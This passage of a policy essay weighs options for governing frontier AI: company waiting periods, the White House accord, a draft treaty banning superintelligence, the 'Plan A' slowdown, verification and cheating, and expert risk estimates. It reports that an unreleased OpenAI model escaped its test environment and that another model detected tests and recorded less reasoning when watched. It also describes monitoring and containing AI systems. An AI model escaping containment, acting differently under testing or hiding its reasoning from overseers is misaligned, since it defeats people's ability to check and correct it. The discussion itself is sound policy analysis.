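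The waiting period would provide only a small part of that time. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds the waiting period to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that forecast, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures depend on one forecasting model and cover only the waiting period. Strict thresholds under the fifth principle might cause a much longer delay.

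### A live test of voluntary restraint

Amodei believes one company can make a whole industry safer by starting a "race to the top". Rivals can copy the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and its good practices attract researchers those rivals also want to hire. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in it.

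This partly answers the objection that the market rewards only safety that customers notice, because AI researchers can judge precautions that customers never see. But the effect is strongest for the leading company, and Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that even its "top" is far from good enough.

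Altman and Musk, who lead other AI companies, endorsed the September essay the day it was published, and Altman promised to accept outside evaluators too, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026). Altman said the next day that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* also reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, was among those who questioned Amodei's motives.

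The companies have since made some real sacrifices. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next models by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Constantin reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who moved earlier. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused frontier training by August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's caution, since its share price rose by almost 16 percent on the day it announced the delay, though other news may have contributed.

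Anthropic's own waiting period suggests that a company can restrain itself only so much when it acts alone. The period is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest one that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. He calls it an experiment and says it may get longer.

OpenAI's pause ended less reassuringly. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that outside testers found that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Since 2025, OpenAI has also said in its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, which is the behaviour that models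 of racing predict.

OpenAI now wants common limits as well. On the day of Amodei's second essay, it proposed that the industry cap how far AI may surpass human abilities and raise the cap as safeguards improve. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI argued that pausing its own training and testing in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that shared standards would prevent this.

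But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity figures. Outsiders also cannot check the figures OpenAI has published.

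### The White House Accord

The nearest thing to a common American standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control that each company should set up:

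1. **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company corrects any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator** makes an independent assessment of the controls.
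4. **An independent committee of the board** oversees the work and receives the reports.

The companies hire their own auditors. The government does not appoint any, and the signatories have not agreed on a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass audits of very different quality. A company that broke its promises would face no penalty under the accord. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accept that it may later make sense to turn the promises into law, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. IANS also quotes Trump as saying at the White House that day, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." A government that believes this has a reason not to press its own companies too hard.

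The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce plans for technical controls by the end of the month. They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But the auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

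In October the government's AI task force told the companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That pressure may deter companies that depend on the government's goodwill, but no Chinese developer has signed the accord.

### Should the industry police itself?

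The media scholar Dave Karpf thinks that arrangements like these give the industry too much control over its own regulation. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that the government requires bank supervisors and that the banks fear heavy fines. Without that pressure, he expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

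Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees working beside them would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earned the same, Karpf thinks the money would have to come from people with a large stake in Anthropic's success.

METR's record so far is better than this argument suggests. It published an unflattering account of OpenAI's agents, and it reported that Anthropic was speeding up while Amodei was calling for a slowdown. But it did both with the companies' permission, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the account. An evaluator that a company can send away offers little protection unless the company wants outsiders to find its mistakes.

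Karpf overstates his case when he writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. The September essay already called on governments to require embedded evaluators, and the November essay asks for mandatory tests. Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Karpf also suspects that Anthropic favours rules that suit Anthropic. This is harder to dismiss, since the company already does some of what Amodei wants the law to require, though rules that benefit Anthropic can still be good ones. Karpf's objection is strongest against the accord, under which the companies choose the people who check them and face no penalty if they fail.

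Governments can also act without new laws. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has argued that the agency could do much more under its existing powers to hold AI companies responsible for the harm their products cause.

### When is national action enough?

National laws can handle some of AI's harms much better than others, and four questions help to tell which:

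- **Is the harm reversible?** If it is, countries can make mistakes, compensate the victims and improve their rules.
- **Does it stay within borders?** If it does, each country bears the cost of its own carelessness and can set its own standards.
- **Can one careless actor cause it?** If so, good behaviour by most developers is not enough.
- **Is there time to respond?** If there is, governments can wait for a clear warning before they agree on anything costly.

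| Harm | Reversible? | Within borders? | Can one actor cause it? | Time to respond? | Is national action enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Mostly | Often not | Yes, on a limited scale | Yes | Mostly |
| Large cyberattack | Partly | No | Yes | Perhaps only hours or days | For much of the recovery, but not for prevention |
| Engineered pandemic | No | No | Yes | Weeks or months | No, though it can save many lives |
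| Strict loss of control | No | No | Yes | Unknown, perhaps none | No |

Some harms that cross borders, such as fraud, can be managed without a global regime. A gang in one country can use AI to imitate the voices of people's relatives in another, and the police may never catch the gang. But banks can delay suspicious payments and refund victims, and a government can require them to do so without other countries' agreement. Each case is also small enough for banks and governments to learn from it.

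A large cyberattack is harder to classify because its damage is only partly reversible. Hospitals and power companies can restore their systems from backups, but patients may die while the systems are down. Each country can strengthen its own networks, and has good reason to do so whatever others decide. But it cannot stop a foreign developer from testing agents carelessly, and a botnet like the one Amodei fears would use computers all over the world. Countries would at least need to warn one another quickly and shut down the hijacked machines on their own territory.

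National preparation can reduce deaths from an engineered pandemic but cannot make a country safe, because a single release anywhere could reach every country. The economist Noah Smith, in his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, sees a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses. He thinks it may hardly matter whether terrorists or rogue AI agents release them. He gives no calculation for his estimate, but a country would be unable to protect itself alone even if the chance were lower.

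Governments can stockpile protective equipment and require DNA manufacturers to check what their customers order, but one country's checks don't stop someone from making a pathogen with DNA ordered in a country that doesn't require them. The most useful international rules on this risk might cover laboratories and DNA suppliers rather than AI models.

Whether companies and governments could manage a loss of control on their own depends on how severe it is. The developer can deal with a deviation. One government may be able to contain a bounded loss of control if every copy of the system runs on its territory. No government could undo a strict loss of control, wherever it began. How much warning there would be is disputed. Governments may have years to agree on rules if AI fails in small ways first, but very little time if AI research accelerates itself.

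Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a loss of control will happen at all, and this result does not refute them. But it means that their preference for resilience over restriction depends on their being right about that. For fraud and most cyberattacks, resilience is a good policy even if they are wrong.

National governments can still do useful work on loss of control before anyone settles the dispute. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, want the United States to take steps now that would have few drawbacks if the danger proved exaggerated, so that it could slow automated AI research later if it had to. They were responding to an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies asked their government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. The request suggests the employees do not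 expect American rules alone to be enough.

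## Would global governance reduce the danger or create new ones?

An international agreement that countries broke in secret, or went to war over, could leave the world worse off than no agreement. The size of these risks depends on what countries agree to do, and an objection that rules out a ban may hardly matter for incident reporting. A ban would stop developers from building AI above a certain level. A slowdown would let them continue, but only as fast as safety research allows. Common testing standards would require them to test their models the same way in every country, and incident reporting would require them to warn others when something went wrong.

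### How a ban would work

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a 15-article treaty that details what a ban would require. The treaty would keep every country from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which might take decades.

The draft's limit on unmonitored chips helps enforce its limits on training runs. Anyone may own 16 H100 chips without supervision, but those chips would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, where training starts to need approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where it is banned. A data centre with 100,000 of the chips could reach 10²⁴ in less than three hours. Inspectors can therefore leave small owners alone and watch the sites that could break the ban quickly.

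A developer who wants to train a model between the two limits must first show the inspectors its code and data. Both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site have to approve the run in writing, and the run may use only techniques from an approved list. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using these models, but not train them much further.

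Countries would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and either monitor it in place or move it to a monitored site. Owners would keep their chips. The authorities could trace the chips through sales records, electricity use, satellite images and informants. Sites with more than 10,000 chips are hard to hide, but those with fewer than 100 are much harder to find, and Scher and colleagues' own timetable allows until the second year to register clusters of 16. Many countries would therefore miss the 120-day deadline without meaning to cheat. Smuggling is another problem. The draft estimates that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

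New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, but it already accepts international nuclear inspections through a separate arrangement. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. With 2025 methods, chips have to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one, so a data centre with slow connections between its chips can run models for customers but cannot train them. Inspectors could also rerun some of the work an operator has declared and check that the results match. If they still can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off.

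The restrictions on research are the most unusual part of the draft. Each year, better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller computers. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the research it prohibits. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. To check compliance, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, but that millions of people have basic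 technical knowledge of AI.

If one country suspected another of hiding something, it could ask for an inspection within 24 hours. An Executive Council would have to approve the request by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely partly on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to make up for this veto.

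Punishment would start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans, and could escalate to sabotage or air strikes on data centres. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, so they sketch how it could happen in stages. In the first two, the United States and China would make a joint declaration, start tracking chips, confidentially tell each other about their most powerful systems, and give warning of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test them in the third stage, then adopt the treaty in the fourth. The dialogue and incident channel that the two countries agreed to this year would fit into the early stages, but neither government has announced such disclosures.

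The draft also concedes serious drawbacks. The world would lose some of AI's benefits, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and companies and financial markets would lose money. The draft calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" and admits that neither government is worried enough to sign. It accepts these drawbacks because it considers racing worse, so the case for it depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is to end in disaster.

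### Plan A: a slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), the plan that Decker attacked, would delay superintelligence rather than rule it out. In the plan, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a forecast.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, outlines its steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and put them in data centres that both can audit. Starting in the early 2030s, companies would train stronger AI under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and spend up to ten years using those systems to work on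 alignment.

The systems do not have to be fully trustworthy for this to work. They would run in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, while AI systems from other companies and countries monitored them. Alexander accepts that such measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan is to stop before building one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he wants the plan to buy time, get companies to publish almost everything about how they train AI, and let other companies and countries catch up. He also wants the slowdown to be reversible, so that nobody gains from the extra computing power if the deal collapses.

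| | Scher and colleagues' draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI development stops | Slightly below the most capable models of 2025 | At the level of top human experts, in the mid-2030s |
| Main limits | Computing used in training, and research | Ability, and progress in algorithms |
| Total computing power | May grow, but the council can limit chip production | Grows enormously |
| Research on frontier AI | Restricted, with a ban on publishing prohibited work | Published |
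| Who regulates companies | Each country, under a joint technical body | Each country, while the others check |
| How long it lasts | As long as necessary, perhaps decades | About a decade, or longer if alignment remains unsolved |

Plan A promises less safety than a successful ban. Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that the plan, or something like it, will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, but he still thinks every alternative is worse.

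Plan A also leaves many decisions open. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how governments would monitor each other, but not how they would decide what to allow. Plan A's proponents replied that countries could settle cases as they arose, and that even this would improve on the present. That may be true at first. But the deal would be under the most strain when governments disagreed about whether a new model was safe, and an agreed way to settle the dispute would then be very useful.

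### Could a country cheat?

The equipment for checking an agreement is only partly developed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, found that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Alexander expects the technology for Plan A to take one or two years. Kokotajlo estimates that it would cost less than $10 billion at first and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre, which is little compared with what companies already spend.

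Trust is harder to establish, because each side may suspect the other of hiding a back door in any chip they share. Naci Cankaya's design at MIRI is based on the premise that rivals can agree to physical inspections but probably never to shared chips. It uses an optical splitter, which divides a light signal, to copy the data leaving a computer, so that each side can rely on its own chips. *If you can't trust then verify* explains the design in plain language. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya presents it as a working draft and invites experts to find mistakes.

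Some cheating would probably succeed anyway. The discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the plan's estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power if it started a year before the deal. The central estimate is the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance of detection. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, that many chips working together could exceed the 10²⁴ training limit in about 11 minutes. A ban therefore cannot depend on the training limit alone once a state has hidden this many chips, although building a superintelligence might take far more computing and so much longer.

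Plan A's defenders reply that a secret project would be too slow. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one answer to critics is that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, and would struggle to use the best legal models without being detected. Alexander says it would need more than a decade to reach runaway progress. A slowdown can work despite some cheating if it ends within that time, but a ban that lasts for generations may not.

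Progress in algorithms could make both plans harder to enforce. Andrea Miotti, who supports a ban, warns in Persuasion that within a few years developing superintelligence might take so few resources that nobody could monitor them. Under Plan A, algorithmic progress slows but research is still published. One critic in a discussion with the AI Futures Project wanted to limit publication to researchers with security clearance. Kokotajlo was open to tighter limits but feared that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials shared a secret, very efficient method, each government could use it without the other knowing.

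A different objection to Plan A, from Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, is that the world would keep adding chips while the deal held back software. It would have about 100 times as many chips by 2033, and 100 times as many again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes runaway AI progress about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold increases, progress would be 25 times as fast. If it collapsed in 2040, progress would be about 600 times as fast, so a process that would once have taken a year could be over in a day.

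Under the plan, if the deal breaks down, countries destroy the data centres built since the deal began. Zvi Mowshowitz and others call this mutually assured compute destruction. It would work only if each government was willing to destroy its own most valuable industry, or its rival's, in the middle of a crisis.

Countries could instead limit the number of chips and let algorithms improve, an option the AI Futures Project takes seriously. But algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects, so this approach would help cheaters more. Scher and colleagues avoid the dilemma by restricting both. That is safer if it works, but it also explains why their draft would require so much of researchers.

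### Would less careful companies catch up?

Decker opposes a treaty partly because he thinks today's leading companies take safety reasonably seriously. If they slow down, others catch up, and companies in a close race may take bigger risks. He would prefer a monopoly, because a company without close rivals can delay a model to fix it.

This is a strong objection to a slowdown that binds only some companies. As a reader of his post replied, it is weaker against Plan A because the plan regulates all new chips and slows every project. A company that reaches a limit shared by all cannot overtake anyone by taking risks. But if the limit disappeared, more developers would be close to the frontier than before, and if Armstrong and colleagues' model is right, they would take more risks than a leader with a comfortable advantage.

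Kokotajlo wants others to catch up, because he thinks a monopoly on AI could let a company or president take control of a country. Decker prefers a monopoly, which is hard to reconcile with his own fear of what people will do with AI. The companies he trusts would have to remain trustworthy with far more power than they have now.

A country's position in the AI race also affects whether it would sign an agreement to slow down. Alexander expects China to accept one because it is behind and would gain from being held level with the United States. The American government has an incentive to refuse, unless it fears losing control of AI more than it values its lead.

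A treaty could also protect the companies and countries that are already ahead. Under the MIRI draft, a company with a large model from before the ban could keep selling it, while a new competitor could not legally train one as large. This advantage would be limited because many older models are freely available. Plan A addresses the problem more directly by requiring companies to publish their methods. But in both plans the United States and China hold most of the power. Other countries could join the draft treaty's council only if both agreed, and Alexander calls their representatives under Plan A "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Those countries may accept this in return for access to chips and AI, but largely because they would have no better choice.

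### Lost benefits

Delaying AI could also delay medicines, cheaper goods and new science. Alexander admits that preventing technological progress has usually been a terrible bet. He adds that advanced AI might help prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics, so a very long delay could increase the total danger even if it made AI safer.

How much a slowdown would sacrifice depends on where development stops. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI never improved again, it would change the world over the next 20 years as much as the internet did. Plan A would give up much less than a ban, because its AI systems would match top human experts. In its scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 percent of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036. A slowdown with such growth would cost little income, but it would not prevent the loss of bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues fear.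 Most economists expect much slower growth. If they are right, a slowdown would sacrifice less but also be less necessary.

### Could enforcement start a war?

The MIRI draft lets any member with credible evidence of a superintelligence project use force to stop it, even against a country that never signed. The force must be proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. Members may not use it to take territory or change a government. They also promise not to retaliate against one another for attacks that meet these conditions.

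A country whose data centres had been attacked would find that promise hard to keep. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran, unlike the countries most able to build superintelligence, had no nuclear weapons. The council would review each attack afterwards, but it acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could veto any criticism of itself.

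Another danger is that a government might act on mistaken intelligence. Scher and colleagues also cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors. Five years later, the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. A government could make the same mistake about AI, because a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that serves customers.

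Supporters can reply that a race might also lead to war, as Rendall and colleagues argue, and that states already have the right to defend themselves without a treaty. Agreed conditions and regular inspections could prevent some attacks by showing that a suspicion was false. This reply is convincing if inspectors are allowed in. If a nuclear power refuses them, the treaty gives its rivals a justification for attacking without making an attack any safer.

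### Could it lead to tyranny?

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian world government could last longer than past totalitarian regimes. Nazi Germany ended because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less extreme after Stalin and Mao died and less committed leaders took over, and richer, freer countries showed their people and officials that another way of life was possible. Under a world government, there would be no other countries to provide that comparison, and new technology could help the government find dissidents and keep its leader alive. Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

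Neither the MIRI draft nor Plan A would create a world government. Countries would keep their own armies and laws, and people could still compare one country with another. But the MIRI draft would let two powerful governments track AI researchers and decide what scientists may publish, and an authoritarian state could easily use such powers against its critics.

How far the monitoring would have to go depends on how many chips dangerous AI needs. As long as it takes thousands, inspectors can watch buildings rather than people. In his essay on the vulnerable world, Bostrom considered what it would take to stop a technology that any small group could use to destroy civilisation. He imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI checked the recordings and alerted officials to anything suspicious. He was describing what such a world might need to survive, not recommending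 it for ours. In their draft, Scher and colleagues would restrict research now, partly to avoid much wider surveillance later, since they doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

They also argue that tyranny is more likely without a treaty, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. This assumes those people could control it, which MIRI thinks is unlikely. If they could not, nobody would become a dictator, and the reason for a treaty would be to prevent extinction. The concentration of power is a strong reason for rules if alignment is expected to succeed, but someone who thinks superintelligence is very far off would see the treaty's own powers as the nearer danger.

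### Testing and reporting

Common tests and incident reports would avoid most of these problems, because they would not require anyone to destroy chips or ban research.

| Objection | Ban | Slowdown | Common testing standards | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret defection | One successful project could defeat it | Some cheating is tolerable for about a decade | A developer could hide a model or cheat on tests | Some incidents would stay secret, but the other reports would still help |
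| Less careful firms catch up | Yes, if some countries stay out | Yes, by design, and dangerous if the deal breaks down | Only if failed tests delay careful firms alone | Hardly at all |
| Lost benefits | Large | Smaller, if the ceiling keeps rising | Small | Almost none |
| Entrenched incumbents | Owners of older models gain | Publishing methods reduces the problem | Large firms can afford tests more easily | Small reporting costs |
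| War over enforcement | Possible | Possible if the deal breaks down | Unlikely | It could prevent a misunderstanding |
| Concentrated power | High, if monitoring spreads to individuals | High, but more open to public view | Low | Low |

Testing still needs verification, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines to include confirming that a developer ran the specified tests and what the results were. Without it, a country could publish excellent results for one model and use another. Testing also reduces the danger only if someone has to act on the results. If a developer must wait after failing a test, the standard becomes a kind of slowdown and faces some of the same objections.

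Incident reporting would be worth having even if AI turned out to be benign. It would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system, but it would give governments practice in sharing sensitive information before they had to agree on limits.

### Three treaties

Past treaties have dealt with secret defection, dangerous knowledge and powerful industries, with very different results.

**The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty** took effect in 1970 and has 191 members. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty offered countries peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb and accepted inspections. It helped that uranium and plutonium for weapons are hard to make, and American promises to defend allies probably mattered as well. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea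 left and built a bomb.

Few suppliers can make AI chips or nuclear material, and large facilities for either are hard to hide. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require the leaders in AI to stop too. The treaty also survived several failures, while Scher and colleagues think a ban on superintelligence could not survive one.

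The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. The convention helped make germ weapons unacceptable, and few countries openly defend them. But compliance is hard to check because laboratories can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons.

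Research on algorithms has the same weakness. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new kind of AI without attracting attention. An AI treaty without inspectors would probably do no better than the convention, and even one with inspectors might control chips much better than it controls research on algorithms.

**The Montreal Protocol** of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Every country has joined, and together they have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals. A few companies made most of them and could develop substitutes. Rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Scientists could detect cheating by measuring the chemicals in the air. When emissions of one banned chemical rose after 2012, scientists traced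 much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery.

Like the production of ozone-depleting chemicals, AI depends on a few manufacturers, and the MIRI draft copies the ozone treaty's trade restrictions by denying chips to countries that do not join. But a secret training run, unlike secret production of those chemicals, leaves nothing in the atmosphere for foreign scientists to measure. One uncontrolled superintelligence could also harm everyone, whereas one violator of the ozone treaty did only limited damage.

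The protocol's first version only halved production of the main chemicals. Governments agreed to phase them out completely three years later, as the evidence grew and substitutes improved. An AI agreement could start with reports and tests and become stricter in the same way. The chemical companies, however, could sell the substitutes instead. AI companies would give up superintelligence more readily if weaker or more specialised systems could provide most of what their customers want.

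## How should governments decide when the probabilities are disputed?

Governments may have to decide on rules for advanced AI before anyone knows how dangerous it is. Published estimates of the chance of a catastrophe range from less than 0.1 percent to 70 percent, partly because people disagree and partly because they have been answering different questions.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

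AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, long before the attack on Hugging Face. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses. AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 percent. When asked what pace of AI progress they would prefer over the next five years, 34 percent of the researchers chose faster, 34 percent slower, and 29 percent unchanged.

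In a newer and much smaller survey, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026 whether AI that improves itself could become a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 percent found this very plausible and another 33 percent somewhat plausible.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked about something more specific: a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Its panel answered in May and June 2026 for two imagined futures. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

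| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The broadest study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by the research group MIT FutureTech and colleagues in Australia. In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Over three rounds, the experts gave estimates, read one another's reasons anonymously and could revise their answers. They saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030 from each of 18 risks if companies and governments kept to their existing practices. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions, their estimates stayed above 10 percent for five risks and above 5 percent for all 24.

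| Risk | Existing practices | With precautions | Share of the danger removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Centralised power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

These figures look far more alarming than the Forecasting Research Institute's, mainly because the study sets a lower threshold for a catastrophe. A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy would qualify. The financial threshold is a hundredth of Bostrom and Ćirković's, and the botnet that Amodei fears could cause losses above it without killing anyone. The 24 figures also can't be added together, because one disaster could count under several headings.

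### What the developers' own staff say

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Common Dreams reported that his colleague Samuel Marks said more senior employees were generally more worried.

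Others gave higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a timeframe. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's estimate is 10 to 25 percent, but Scher and colleagues quote him as describing the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction.

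Employees of AI companies can see models that outsiders can't, so governments have good reason to listen to them. But people who fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety and to speak up, so their estimates don't show what a typical employee thinks. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

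### Why the numbers differ

Estimates of the risk depend heavily on the size of the disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The same panel put the chance that AI would cause the deaths of a tenth of humanity by then at between 1 and 5 percent.

Researchers' estimates can change with the wording of a question, even when the event is the same. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. In the 2024 round, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating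 every occupation. Since estimates for nearly the same event can differ by 56 years, the answers about extinction are probably not very firm either.

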